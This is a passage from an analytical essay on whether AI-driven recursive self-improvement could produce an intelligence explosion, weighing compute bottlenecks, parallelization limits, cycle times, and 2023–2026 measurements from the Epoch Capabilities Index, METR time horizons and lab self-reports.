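where E is the computing power for experiments and L is labour. At σ = 1 it becomes the square root of EL. The table shows how many times research effort rises when labour grows and experimental computing power stays fixed.

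| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The third row is close to an example in Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. With ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83), an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

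Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for accelerating growth in each case when the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, it is the familiar condition that r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, effort has a maximum, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

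Strong enough complementarity therefore prevents both a singularity and lasting acceleration, but it still allows a sudden jump in speed. Suppose efficiency had been doubling every six months, research suddenly became 30 times as fast, and β was 1, so that progress was linear from then on. Efficiency would still rise more than 40-fold in the first year.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. If a firm buys much more computing power per employee when chips become cheaper relative to wages, labour and computing power are good substitutes. This method gives a σ of 2.58. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so Whitfill and Wu also counted how many experiments of that size each firm could run. With that measure, the estimate is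 −0.10. The true value cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

The estimates differ because computing became cheaper relative to wages while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. As the price of chips fell, firms spent a growing share of their money on them, as buyers do when they can substitute one input for another. But the largest training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose despite cheaper chips. Buyers who spend a growing share of their money on something that is getting more expensive usually do so because they can't replace it.

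The evidence for both estimates is weak, especially for the second. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They set it at a third of training computing for every firm and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this practically assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments a firm could run never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, which makes the ratio of research to training computing nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio would not bias σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

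The estimate of 2.58 is also somewhat uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, but only by about one standard error.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) provides a formula for r. Applied to growth rates for efficiency, staff and computing power at OpenAI, with computing given two thirds of the weight in research effort, the formula gives an r of about 0.96. In the middle case, where σ is 1, if computing power stops growing, only labour's one-third weight still counts, so the effective r falls to about 0.32. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 64% longer than the last. If the first took a month, efficiency would still rise about 20-fold in a year.

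*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and should run experiments instead. A company could give teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much progress each makes. It could also check whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones, but a full test would require a frontier-sized run, which very few organizations can afford. The paper suggests making such trials cheaper by using AI labour in place of people, or simply asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

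In reply to the whole objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing needed for experiments. If doubling efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the condition goes back to r above 1. This reply works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but not if they need experiments near the frontier, because the algorithms that let an experiment use less computing also make the frontier model more capable. If a test has to use a tenth as much computing as the largest run, better algorithms don't change that fraction.

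AI could also get better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' "taste" in experiments with that of human experts and estimates how quickly AI taste improves as general capability rises. When this estimate is used in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, better taste alone leads to a singularity in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. This result assumes that taste keeps improving at the measured rate throughout the forecast, which a short record can't show.

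### Gains that appear only at large scale

Whether small experiments are enough depends partly on how algorithms behave as training runs grow. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing innovations from a small model and measuring how much more computing it then needed.

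The tested innovations made the small model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text one piece at a time. Adding published estimates for other improvements still left the total gain under 100-fold.

They then trained models of different sizes and found that the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, became more valuable as the runs grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the amount of computing that notable models typically used in 2023, which is well below that of the largest runs, implies a 352-fold gain. A better way of dividing computing power between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. All the other improvements together add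 a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the doublings in that total.

These figures come from a long extrapolation. The experimental models had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so a small error in the measured trend would make a large difference at the scale of 2023 models. The study also leaves out later advances, such as models that reason at length before they answer.

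If the finding holds, some of the past growth in efficiency was a by-product of buying more chips. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as training runs grow, even if nobody discovers anything new. That growth would stop immediately if computing power were fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts their estimates of efficiency growth at 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold for frontier runs. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the rate for small runs implies an r of about 0.46, and the rate for frontier runs implies an r slightly above 1.

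But even with a fixed stock of chips, new discoveries can bring larger gains than those Gundlach and colleagues found in small models. If researchers in 2012 had already had the chips of 2023, the Transformer would have given them its 352-fold gain as soon as they invented it. A company that starts with a huge stock of chips can also benefit from new methods at that scale.

Methods that excel only in large runs are harder to find because they may look ordinary in a small test, or even worse than what they replace. Researchers then have to use scarce computing power on large tests, as in Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments. Scale dependence doesn't itself set a maximum speed, but it can end the acceleration by bringing r below 1 or by making large experiments indispensable.

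### Work that has to happen in sequence

More chips would not remove every delay. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research organization Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) imagines a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

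Jones's equation doesn't limit how much adding researchers can speed up progress. The parameter λ allows for duplicated work, but if λ is 1/2, a hundredfold increase in researchers makes progress ten times as fast, and a millionfold increase makes it a thousand times as fast. Trammell therefore adds another input, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever helps researchers divide up work, do it simultaneously and combine the results, such as an accurate factory simulator or software that coordinates AI agents. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

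The table applies this idea to Jones's equation, assuming that r is 1.5, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. It also assumes that parallelization technology is the scarcer input in every row except the first.

| Growth in capacity for parallel work with each doubling of efficiency | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold or more | 79% as long | infinite after 4.8 months |
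| 1.74-fold | 91% as long | infinite after 11 months |
| 1.59-fold | the same time | 4,096 times |
| 1.41-fold | 112% as long | about 230 times |

Depending on how fast this capacity grows, the limit may have no effect, delay the singularity, or prevent both the singularity and the acceleration. An estimate of r is not enough to determine which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the main constraint, so the historical record contains little information about what happens when researchers become abundant. An explosion on fixed inputs still requires an r of at least 1, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

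A company could not get enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion parameters, each either 0 or 1, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and storing them all would take far more space than the observable universe contains. Experiments also have to build on earlier results, and a single training run consists largely of calculations that must be done in sequence. More chips let a company do more runs at once, but shortening each run takes better technology.

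A more promising argument is that AI systems will coordinate much better than people. New copies can start with everything the old ones know, and they can share code and records without years of training. Trammell accepts that this could produce a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but there would still be a limit. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

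*AgentRxiv* (2025) reports that three automated AI laboratories working in parallel reached performance milestones sooner than one working alone, but they duplicated some experiments and cost about $280 in total, compared with $92. Three laboratories are far too few to show where the benefit of adding more runs out. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time.

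### The tasks left over

The limits above apply even if AI does all the research. If people still have to do some of it, their tasks can become the weak links that Charles Jones describes, which take up a growing share of the time and money as everything else gets faster and cheaper.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how this can make an acceleration temporary. Suppose training a model consists of two steps, each using 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI halves the computing needed for that step every month, the total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25. Overall efficiency rises by 33% in the first month, 20% in the second and 11% in the third. It can never more than double, even if progress on the improvable step goes to infinity at a finite date.

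The paper calls such episodes "growth spurts" and considers them very likely, since AI will help more with some parts of training than others. It expects the largest gains on tasks where people can easily check the results, such as making a program run faster without changing its output. Testing a new model design is slower and more expensive.

Human labour differs a little because people can move to the tasks that AI can't do. If AI takes over half the tasks at negligible cost, researchers can all work on the other half, which doubles their output there. The effect on total research also depends on how well progress on some tasks can make up for a lack of progress on others. Tadepalli sets σ for research tasks at 0.61. The table compares that case with one in which every task must advance in strict proportion.

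| Share of tasks only people can do | Maximum research effort, strict proportion | Maximum research effort, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 134,000 times |

Each figure is the maximum speed-up from unlimited AI labour, relative to what the same people would achieve alone. In the middle row, where a tenth of the work is left to people, the maximum is either large or enormous, depending on the assumption about tasks.

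If the share of tasks done by people stops shrinking, research effort has a fixed maximum. Progress then eventually slows if ideas keep getting harder to find, as it does when computing power for experiments is fixed. But the share may keep shrinking without ever reaching zero, and each reduction raises the maximum. In Tadepalli's model, growth can then accelerate to a singularity even though people always do some of the tasks.

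This requires the returns on capability to exceed 1, meaning the maximum more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

The estimate relies on the rising length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete, and on an assumption about how many longer tasks remain. It could be far too optimistic if the last human tasks are difficult for reasons other than length. An experienced researcher may need only an afternoon to choose a problem to work on, so a trend in task length may be a poor guide to when AI will choose problems well.

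### How long each cycle takes

Even if AI does every task and has all the computing power it can use, each cycle of improvement takes some time, called the generation time. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ the amount that cycle adds to A. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord proves that growth reaches a singularity if and only if the total time T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite and the total gain ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

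If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below some fixed level however many cycles there are. But if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many cycles finish by a certain date, and A passes every level before then.

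Larger gains therefore cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord compares two processes to show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The generation times sum to infinity, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, and adds only 1/n to A. The generation times have a finite sum, so the process reaches a singularity.

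The process without a singularity nevertheless grows far faster over the first few years. If both start at A = 1, it reaches a number with 620 digits after four cycles, or just over two years. By then the other has only reached about 3, and its singularity is still almost a century away. Knowing which process has the singularity therefore helps very little in predicting the next few years.

A minimum generation time is enough to rule out a singularity. Suppose the first four cycles take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, as in Solomonoff's sequence, but every cycle after that still takes 0.25 years. Each cycle doubles A, which starts at 1.

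| Years since the start | Every cycle takes 2 years | Floor of 0.25 years | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | infinite |
| 5 | 4 | 512 | |
| 10 | 32 | 537 million | |

With the floor, growth stops accelerating after 3.75 years and becomes exponential, at 16-fold a year. There is no singularity, but after five years A is 512 times its starting level, so those years have added 511 times as much as all earlier progress. The result depends heavily on the floor. If cycles could not get shorter than six months, A would be 64 times its starting level after five years, and with a floor of one year it would be 16 times.

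Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on how long each round of self-improvement takes. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, within seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Designing better ways to train the model takes months. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient algorithms can make training runs shorter as well as cheaper. This would lower the floor, but only if companies used the gains to shorten training instead of training larger models in the same time.

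Growth can still accelerate when cycles have a minimum length. If every cycle takes three months but squares A instead of doubling it, A goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in a year. This is a double exponential, like Kurzweil's stronger law, so it never reaches a singularity. In continuous equations where the rate depends only on A, such growth occurs only in the narrow gap that Moravec found just below a singularity. With a minimum cycle length, it is the normal result whenever the gain from each cycle rises more than proportionally with A.

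Doubling times can therefore be misleading. In the squaring example, they halve every three months and approach zero, much as they would before a singularity, even though the generation time stays constant. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training by trial and error.

He considers it quite plausible that each cycle will improve AI by a roughly constant percentage once the generation time reaches its floor. In that case, growth would start as an exponential at the pace of human research, accelerate while AI shortened the cycles, and settle into a much faster exponential before approaching a ceiling. If this made research ten times faster, a company would make ten years of human-pace progress every year while the fast exponential lasted.

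## Frontier AI measured from 2023 to 2026

If AI systems were already speeding up their own development, the leading models' test results should show it. Researchers track these models mainly with two measures. Another year at the recent pace would add several times as much as all progress so far on one measure, and about a third of the gain since 2023 on the other.

### Index points and working hours

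The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI introduced it in October 2025 because leading models kept reaching the top scores on individual tests, called benchmarks, after which those tests could not be used to compare them. The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. According to Globaia, which charts the index, a fitting procedure estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from models tested on several of them, and gives every model a single capability score. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, fixed at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

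METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures models in human working time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, though the model itself may have finished such tasks much sooner.

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR finds a model's horizon by running it about eight times on each task and fitting a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length. The horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new models, also gives an 80% horizon, and this can be far shorter. For example, if a model has even odds of success at 16 hours and its odds halve each time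 the task length doubles, its odds are 2 to 1 at eight hours and 4 to 1, or 80%, at four hours. Its 80% horizon is therefore four hours.

The table gives both measures for five models. The scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The horizons come from the revised set of tasks that METR (2026) adopted in January, except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR tested later.

| Model | Release | Index | 50% time horizon |
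|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 12 hours |

The measures usually rank models in the same order, but the gaps between models can differ. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 tie on the index, yet the horizon of Opus 4.5 is 1.5 times as long. METR's tasks all involve software, while the index covers a wider range of subjects.

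Neither series is very precise. The 90% interval for GPT-4's index score runs from 121 to 130, and Epoch refits the whole index when it adds models or benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 earlier models on the revised tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. A correction in March 2026 then shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

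### The same progress on four scales

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scores 167 on Epoch's index, about 41 points above GPT-4. The frontier has recently risen by 14 points a year. Another year at that pace would add about 34% as much as the total gain since GPT-4.

The longest time horizon METR has published is 16 hours or more, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute recently estimated that horizons are doubling about every four months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow to 128 hours in a year, a gain of 112 hours, or seven times all the previous progress.

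The choice of doubling time changes this figure considerably but does not change the conclusion. The ratio is 2.3 with the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported for the years since 2019, and 16 with the 89-day doubling time that it estimated in January 2026 for the period since 2024.

The two measures give similar ratios when both are on the same kind of scale. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times. Another year adds three doublings, which gives a ratio of 0.37, almost the same as the ratio for the index. For this reason, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons when it compares them with its own index.

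| Scale | Gain since GPT-4 | Gain in another year | Future-to-past ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | 41 points | 14 points | 0.34 |
| Doublings of the time horizon | 8.1 | 3 | 0.37 |
| Time horizon in hours | 16 | 112 | 7 |
| e raised to the power of the index | 10^17.7-fold | 1.2-million-fold | 1.2 million |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines capability as in the last row because this makes the equations for feedback easier to write. Nobody claims that a model is a million times as useful as its predecessor from a year earlier, but the test scores don't rule out this scale.

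For the models in the first table, the index seems to rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon. It rose 3.8 points per doubling of the horizon between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 3.7 points per doubling between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. METR's method makes such a match likely, since its curve uses the logarithm of task length to represent difficulty.

The index also has no natural zero, so the amount of past progress it shows depends on where we start counting. StableLM 7B, a small open model from April 2023, scores only 54. If we count from that score instead of GPT-4's, the ratio for the next year falls from 0.34 to 0.12. The starting point hardly affects the ratio when progress is measured in hours, because almost all of the 16 hours were gained recently.

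The choice between hours and doublings should depend on how people use the models. If a company wants to hand over a 128-hour project that nobody knows in advance how to divide, a model that can only manage 16 hours is no use to it. But if its staff can split the project into eight parts and check each one, a longer horizon only saves them the splitting and checking. Some work is of each kind, so the value of a longer horizon probably rises faster than the number of doublings and, for many users, more slowly than the number of hours.

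### A time horizon without limit

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains why arguments about scale are hard to settle. People don't agree on what intelligence is, and some researchers think it isn't a matter of capability. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new capabilities from a given amount of data and computing power. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, the ranking wouldn't determine what number to give each system.

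As with the chess ratings, taking a logarithm can turn exponential growth into a straight line but cannot remove a singularity. Ord worries more about measures that can go to infinity while a system's other abilities stay limited. He compares METR's time horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures. An infinite horizon would mean the system could do the kinds of task in METR's set with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

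The usual 50% horizon requires even less than Ord suggests. A system that completed 60% of tasks at every length, from a minute to a year, would have an infinite 50% horizon but no 80% horizon. This extreme case shows that the horizon depends on how steeply success falls with length as well as on how often the system succeeds. A model that became better only at recovering from its mistakes in long tasks could lengthen its horizon enormously while improving very little at short tasks.

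The same gap between measures matters for recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the narrow capability of finding better algorithms from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. The narrow capability could amplify itself without much progress elsewhere, like the programming ability in Chalmers's example, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate even if output did not. According to the paper, this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, though a narrow system might find a method of learning that helps everywhere.

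### A steeper line that stayed straight

Progress on the index sped up at about the time OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put the change in April 2024, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found that METR's trend became 40% faster in October 2024. The data from before 2023 in that analysis are very uncertain. The newer analysis begins with GPT-4 and compares kinds of model instead. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year up to February 2025, and the frontier has gained 14 a year since September 2024.

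There is little sign so far of a feedback loop strong enough to sustain acceleration, which would have kept making the line steeper. The frontier rose at 14.8 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This looks more like Philippon's account of productivity, in which a new technology makes the line steeper once and it then stays straight. But a straight line on this index corresponds to steady doubling of the time horizon, so the record is evidence of additive growth on the index and exponential growth in the time horizon.

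However, a modest acceleration would not be detectable in these data. Extending Epoch's trend to the day of GPT-6 Astra's release gives a score of 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 167, slightly above the trend and well inside the interval. If the pace had risen steadily from 14 to 20 points a year over the previous twelve months, the frontier would have gained only about 3 extra points, and a score 3 points above the trend would also have been inside the interval.

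Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which METR and other outside organizations tested before its release (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, when Epoch's trend line was at about 168.

That release also shows progress that a capability score leaves out. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the new Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Judged by score alone, this is a small step, but someone who pays for thousands of such tasks might care much more about the fall in cost, which took eleven weeks.

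### What the laboratories report about themselves

Outside tests can't show how much AI contributes to research inside the companies that build it, so most of the evidence comes from those companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these estimates.

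This measure cannot exceed 100%, so projections depend heavily on how it is extrapolated. The share was 1% in February 2026. If it rose by as many percentage points in the next six months as in the previous six, it would reach 51% by February 2027. If the odds grew by the same factor as before, it would reach 92%. If the share itself kept multiplying at the same rate, it would pass the 100% maximum before the end of 2026.

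Despite this rapid rise, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The work still done by people could explain this. If the 26% is a share of working time, the 74% left to people would limit research as a whole to 1.35 times its old pace, even if Claude's part took no time. The limit would be higher if the people who used to do Claude's part moved to the remaining work.

Other figures also show a larger increase in activity than in results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Anthropic's report that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In METR's survey of technical workers, the estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times. All of these figures are hard to interpret, since extra code may be worth little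 and people are poor judges of their own productivity, but they have been rising.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. According to Help Net Security's report on the announcement, people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

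The technology writer Ramez Naam is unconvinced that any of this is an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even as scores on other tests kept rising. OpenAI's claim could still be true, because a model can be a useful intern without being much better than the previous model. But the feedback loop is weak if better models don't do noticeably more of the real research, however much they already do.

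Tests of AI on narrower research problems give more support to the idea of recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes the companies' own reports, in which models generally beat people who get between 8 and 40 hours for an optimization problem, but often fail at complex debugging. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in a project with its researchers' decisions, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

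METR also tested how much more an AI agent achieves as it spends more money. The agent had to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Interviews with the volunteers suggest that each 1% of extra speed costs about $2,500 of human labour. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its gains nearly stopped once it had spent a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, so it's weak evidence about agents in general, but it fits Hanson's point about tools, that quick early gains from a loop need not continue.

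### Fifteen per cent for each point

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026) tries to estimate the strength of the whole loop. If the best model gains one point on the Epoch index, researchers who use it get more done, so effective research effort rises by some percentage. The extra effort raises algorithmic efficiency by a percentage that depends on the returns to research, r. Greater efficiency then makes the next model more capable. If one point eventually produces more than one further point, acceleration can sustain itself.

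The paper has figures for two of the three steps. It sets r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. For the last step, it uses the slope of the index against training compute, the computing power used to train a model. Multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) is associated with a 6.5-point rise in the index. The paper assumes that the same increase in algorithmic efficiency would have the same effect.

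The remaining step is how much one index point raises research effort. The loop sustains acceleration if

1 × 6.5 × (proportional rise in research effort per point) > 1,

so the rise must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. The arbitrary units of the index don't affect the verdict, since a scale with points half as large would double the 6.5 and halve the effort gained per point.

The paper compares the threshold with the productivity gained over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster, and one found that it slowed them down. If AI has since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they estimate, the gain per point is (ln 4)/16, or about 9%. That is below the 15% threshold, so the paper concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration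 has not begun.

A loop of this strength still amplifies outside gains. Each point produces about 0.56 of a point in the next round, 0.32 in the one after that, and so on. If nothing else changed, an outside gain of one point would eventually grow to about 2.3 points.

### How a tenfold estimate reverses the result

The paper's figure of threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency covers only the main training run and dates from 2024. The paper also lists alternatives, including an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of building a model is included. If research effort still grows threefold, r becomes ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold then falls to 1/(2.1 × 6.5), or about 7%, which is below the estimated 9%. Each round of the loop would return about 1.2 points for every point put in.

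The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, which comes only from arithmetic on figures in its tables. The conclusion changes if efficiency grows more than about sevenfold a year.

But the tenfold estimate is hard to reconcile with the other numbers in the calibration. At 6.5 points for every factor of e, tenfold growth in efficiency would by itself add 15 points a year to the index. Training compute has also grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, which should add another 9 or 10 points, but the index has risen by only 14 points a year. Either training runs have almost stopped growing, or each increase in efficiency adds fewer points than the calibration assumes.

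The next table shows how much this matters. The last column uses a value below 6.5 where necessary, so that efficiency growth and 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute together produce the observed 14 points.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold with 6.5 points | Threshold if the index rises by 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 21% |
| 3-fold | 15% | 19% |
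| 3.5-fold | 13% | 17% |
| 10-fold | 7% | 13% |

With this adjustment, the 9% is below the threshold in every row. The lowest growth rate is close to the rate in the paper's example of a fixed goal, where the training time needed to match the performance of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold in seven years. The adjustment is uncertain because data on the training compute of models since 2024 are scarce. If the largest runs have grown slowly, the 7% threshold could be about right.

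The 9% figure is at least as uncertain as the thresholds. The paper describes the fourfold uplift as very likely an overestimate. If the true figure is twofold, the gain per point is 4.3%, which is below every threshold in the table. The gain in total research effort is also smaller than the uplift in people's own work, because research uses chips as well as people. If labour accounts for a third of the effort, a fourfold uplift raises the total only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

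Research effort may also have been growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share may still be small, and the paper leaves it out because nobody outside the company knows its size. If total effort grew more than about 3.7-fold a year, r would fall enough to put the 9% below the threshold again, even with tenfold growth in efficiency.

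However, the 9% is an average over 16 points, and recent points have probably added more than earlier ones. If the uplift had risen from twofold to fourfold over only the last four points, each would have raised productivity by about 17%, which is above the original threshold of 15%.

Seeing this in a single step between models would require very good data. The paper gives Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 as an example of models one index point apart, for which the threshold would be a 15% rise in productivity. In Epoch's later data they are 1.8 points apart, which would raise the threshold to about 30%, and their 90% intervals overlap.

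Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. They say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, and they think none of the evidence for particular bottlenecks is overwhelming. Because the result is so easily reversed, their summary is fairer than a verdict either way. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) 8%, that the growth of training compute and efficiency combined would triple in speed by 2029. They answered before nearly all of the evidence from 2026 was available.

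### Progress bought with chips and staff

Companies kept adding chips and people while the index rose in a straight line, so the line does not show what AI could achieve through feedback alone. By the calibration's figures, larger training runs account for more than half of the index's yearly rise. The rest comes from better algorithms, which researchers found with the help of the added people and chips.

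Growth from added resources can't be cleanly separated from growth through feedback, because more capable models attract the money that pays for the next ones. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still fund most of their spending. This economic loop can speed up progress even if AI contributes nothing to research. It can also stop much sooner, for example if investors lose patience or communities refuse to host data centres. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 data centre projects in the United States were cancelled because of local opposition.

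The calibration suggests roughly what would happen if training runs stopped growing but efficiency still tripled every year. Over the next year, the index would gain about 7 points (0.17 times its gain since GPT-4) instead of 14, and the time horizon would grow by roughly two to three times its present length.

Now suppose that staff and chips for research stopped growing too, and that AI gave researchers no further help. With r = 1 and no duplicated work, efficiency would rise by a constant amount each year. The index would gain a little under 5 points in the first year and a little under 3 in the second. The time horizon would still roughly double in the first year. Measured by time horizon, the first year could therefore match all past progress, but the second would fall short.

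Even this may be too generous, because some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case where better algorithms raise capability only until they match the size of the largest run. Once companies with a fixed stock of chips reached that point, further discoveries of the same kind would add nothing. The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation of the record, which is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to huge runs because their employers were paying for huge runs. If companies stopped getting more chips, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs.
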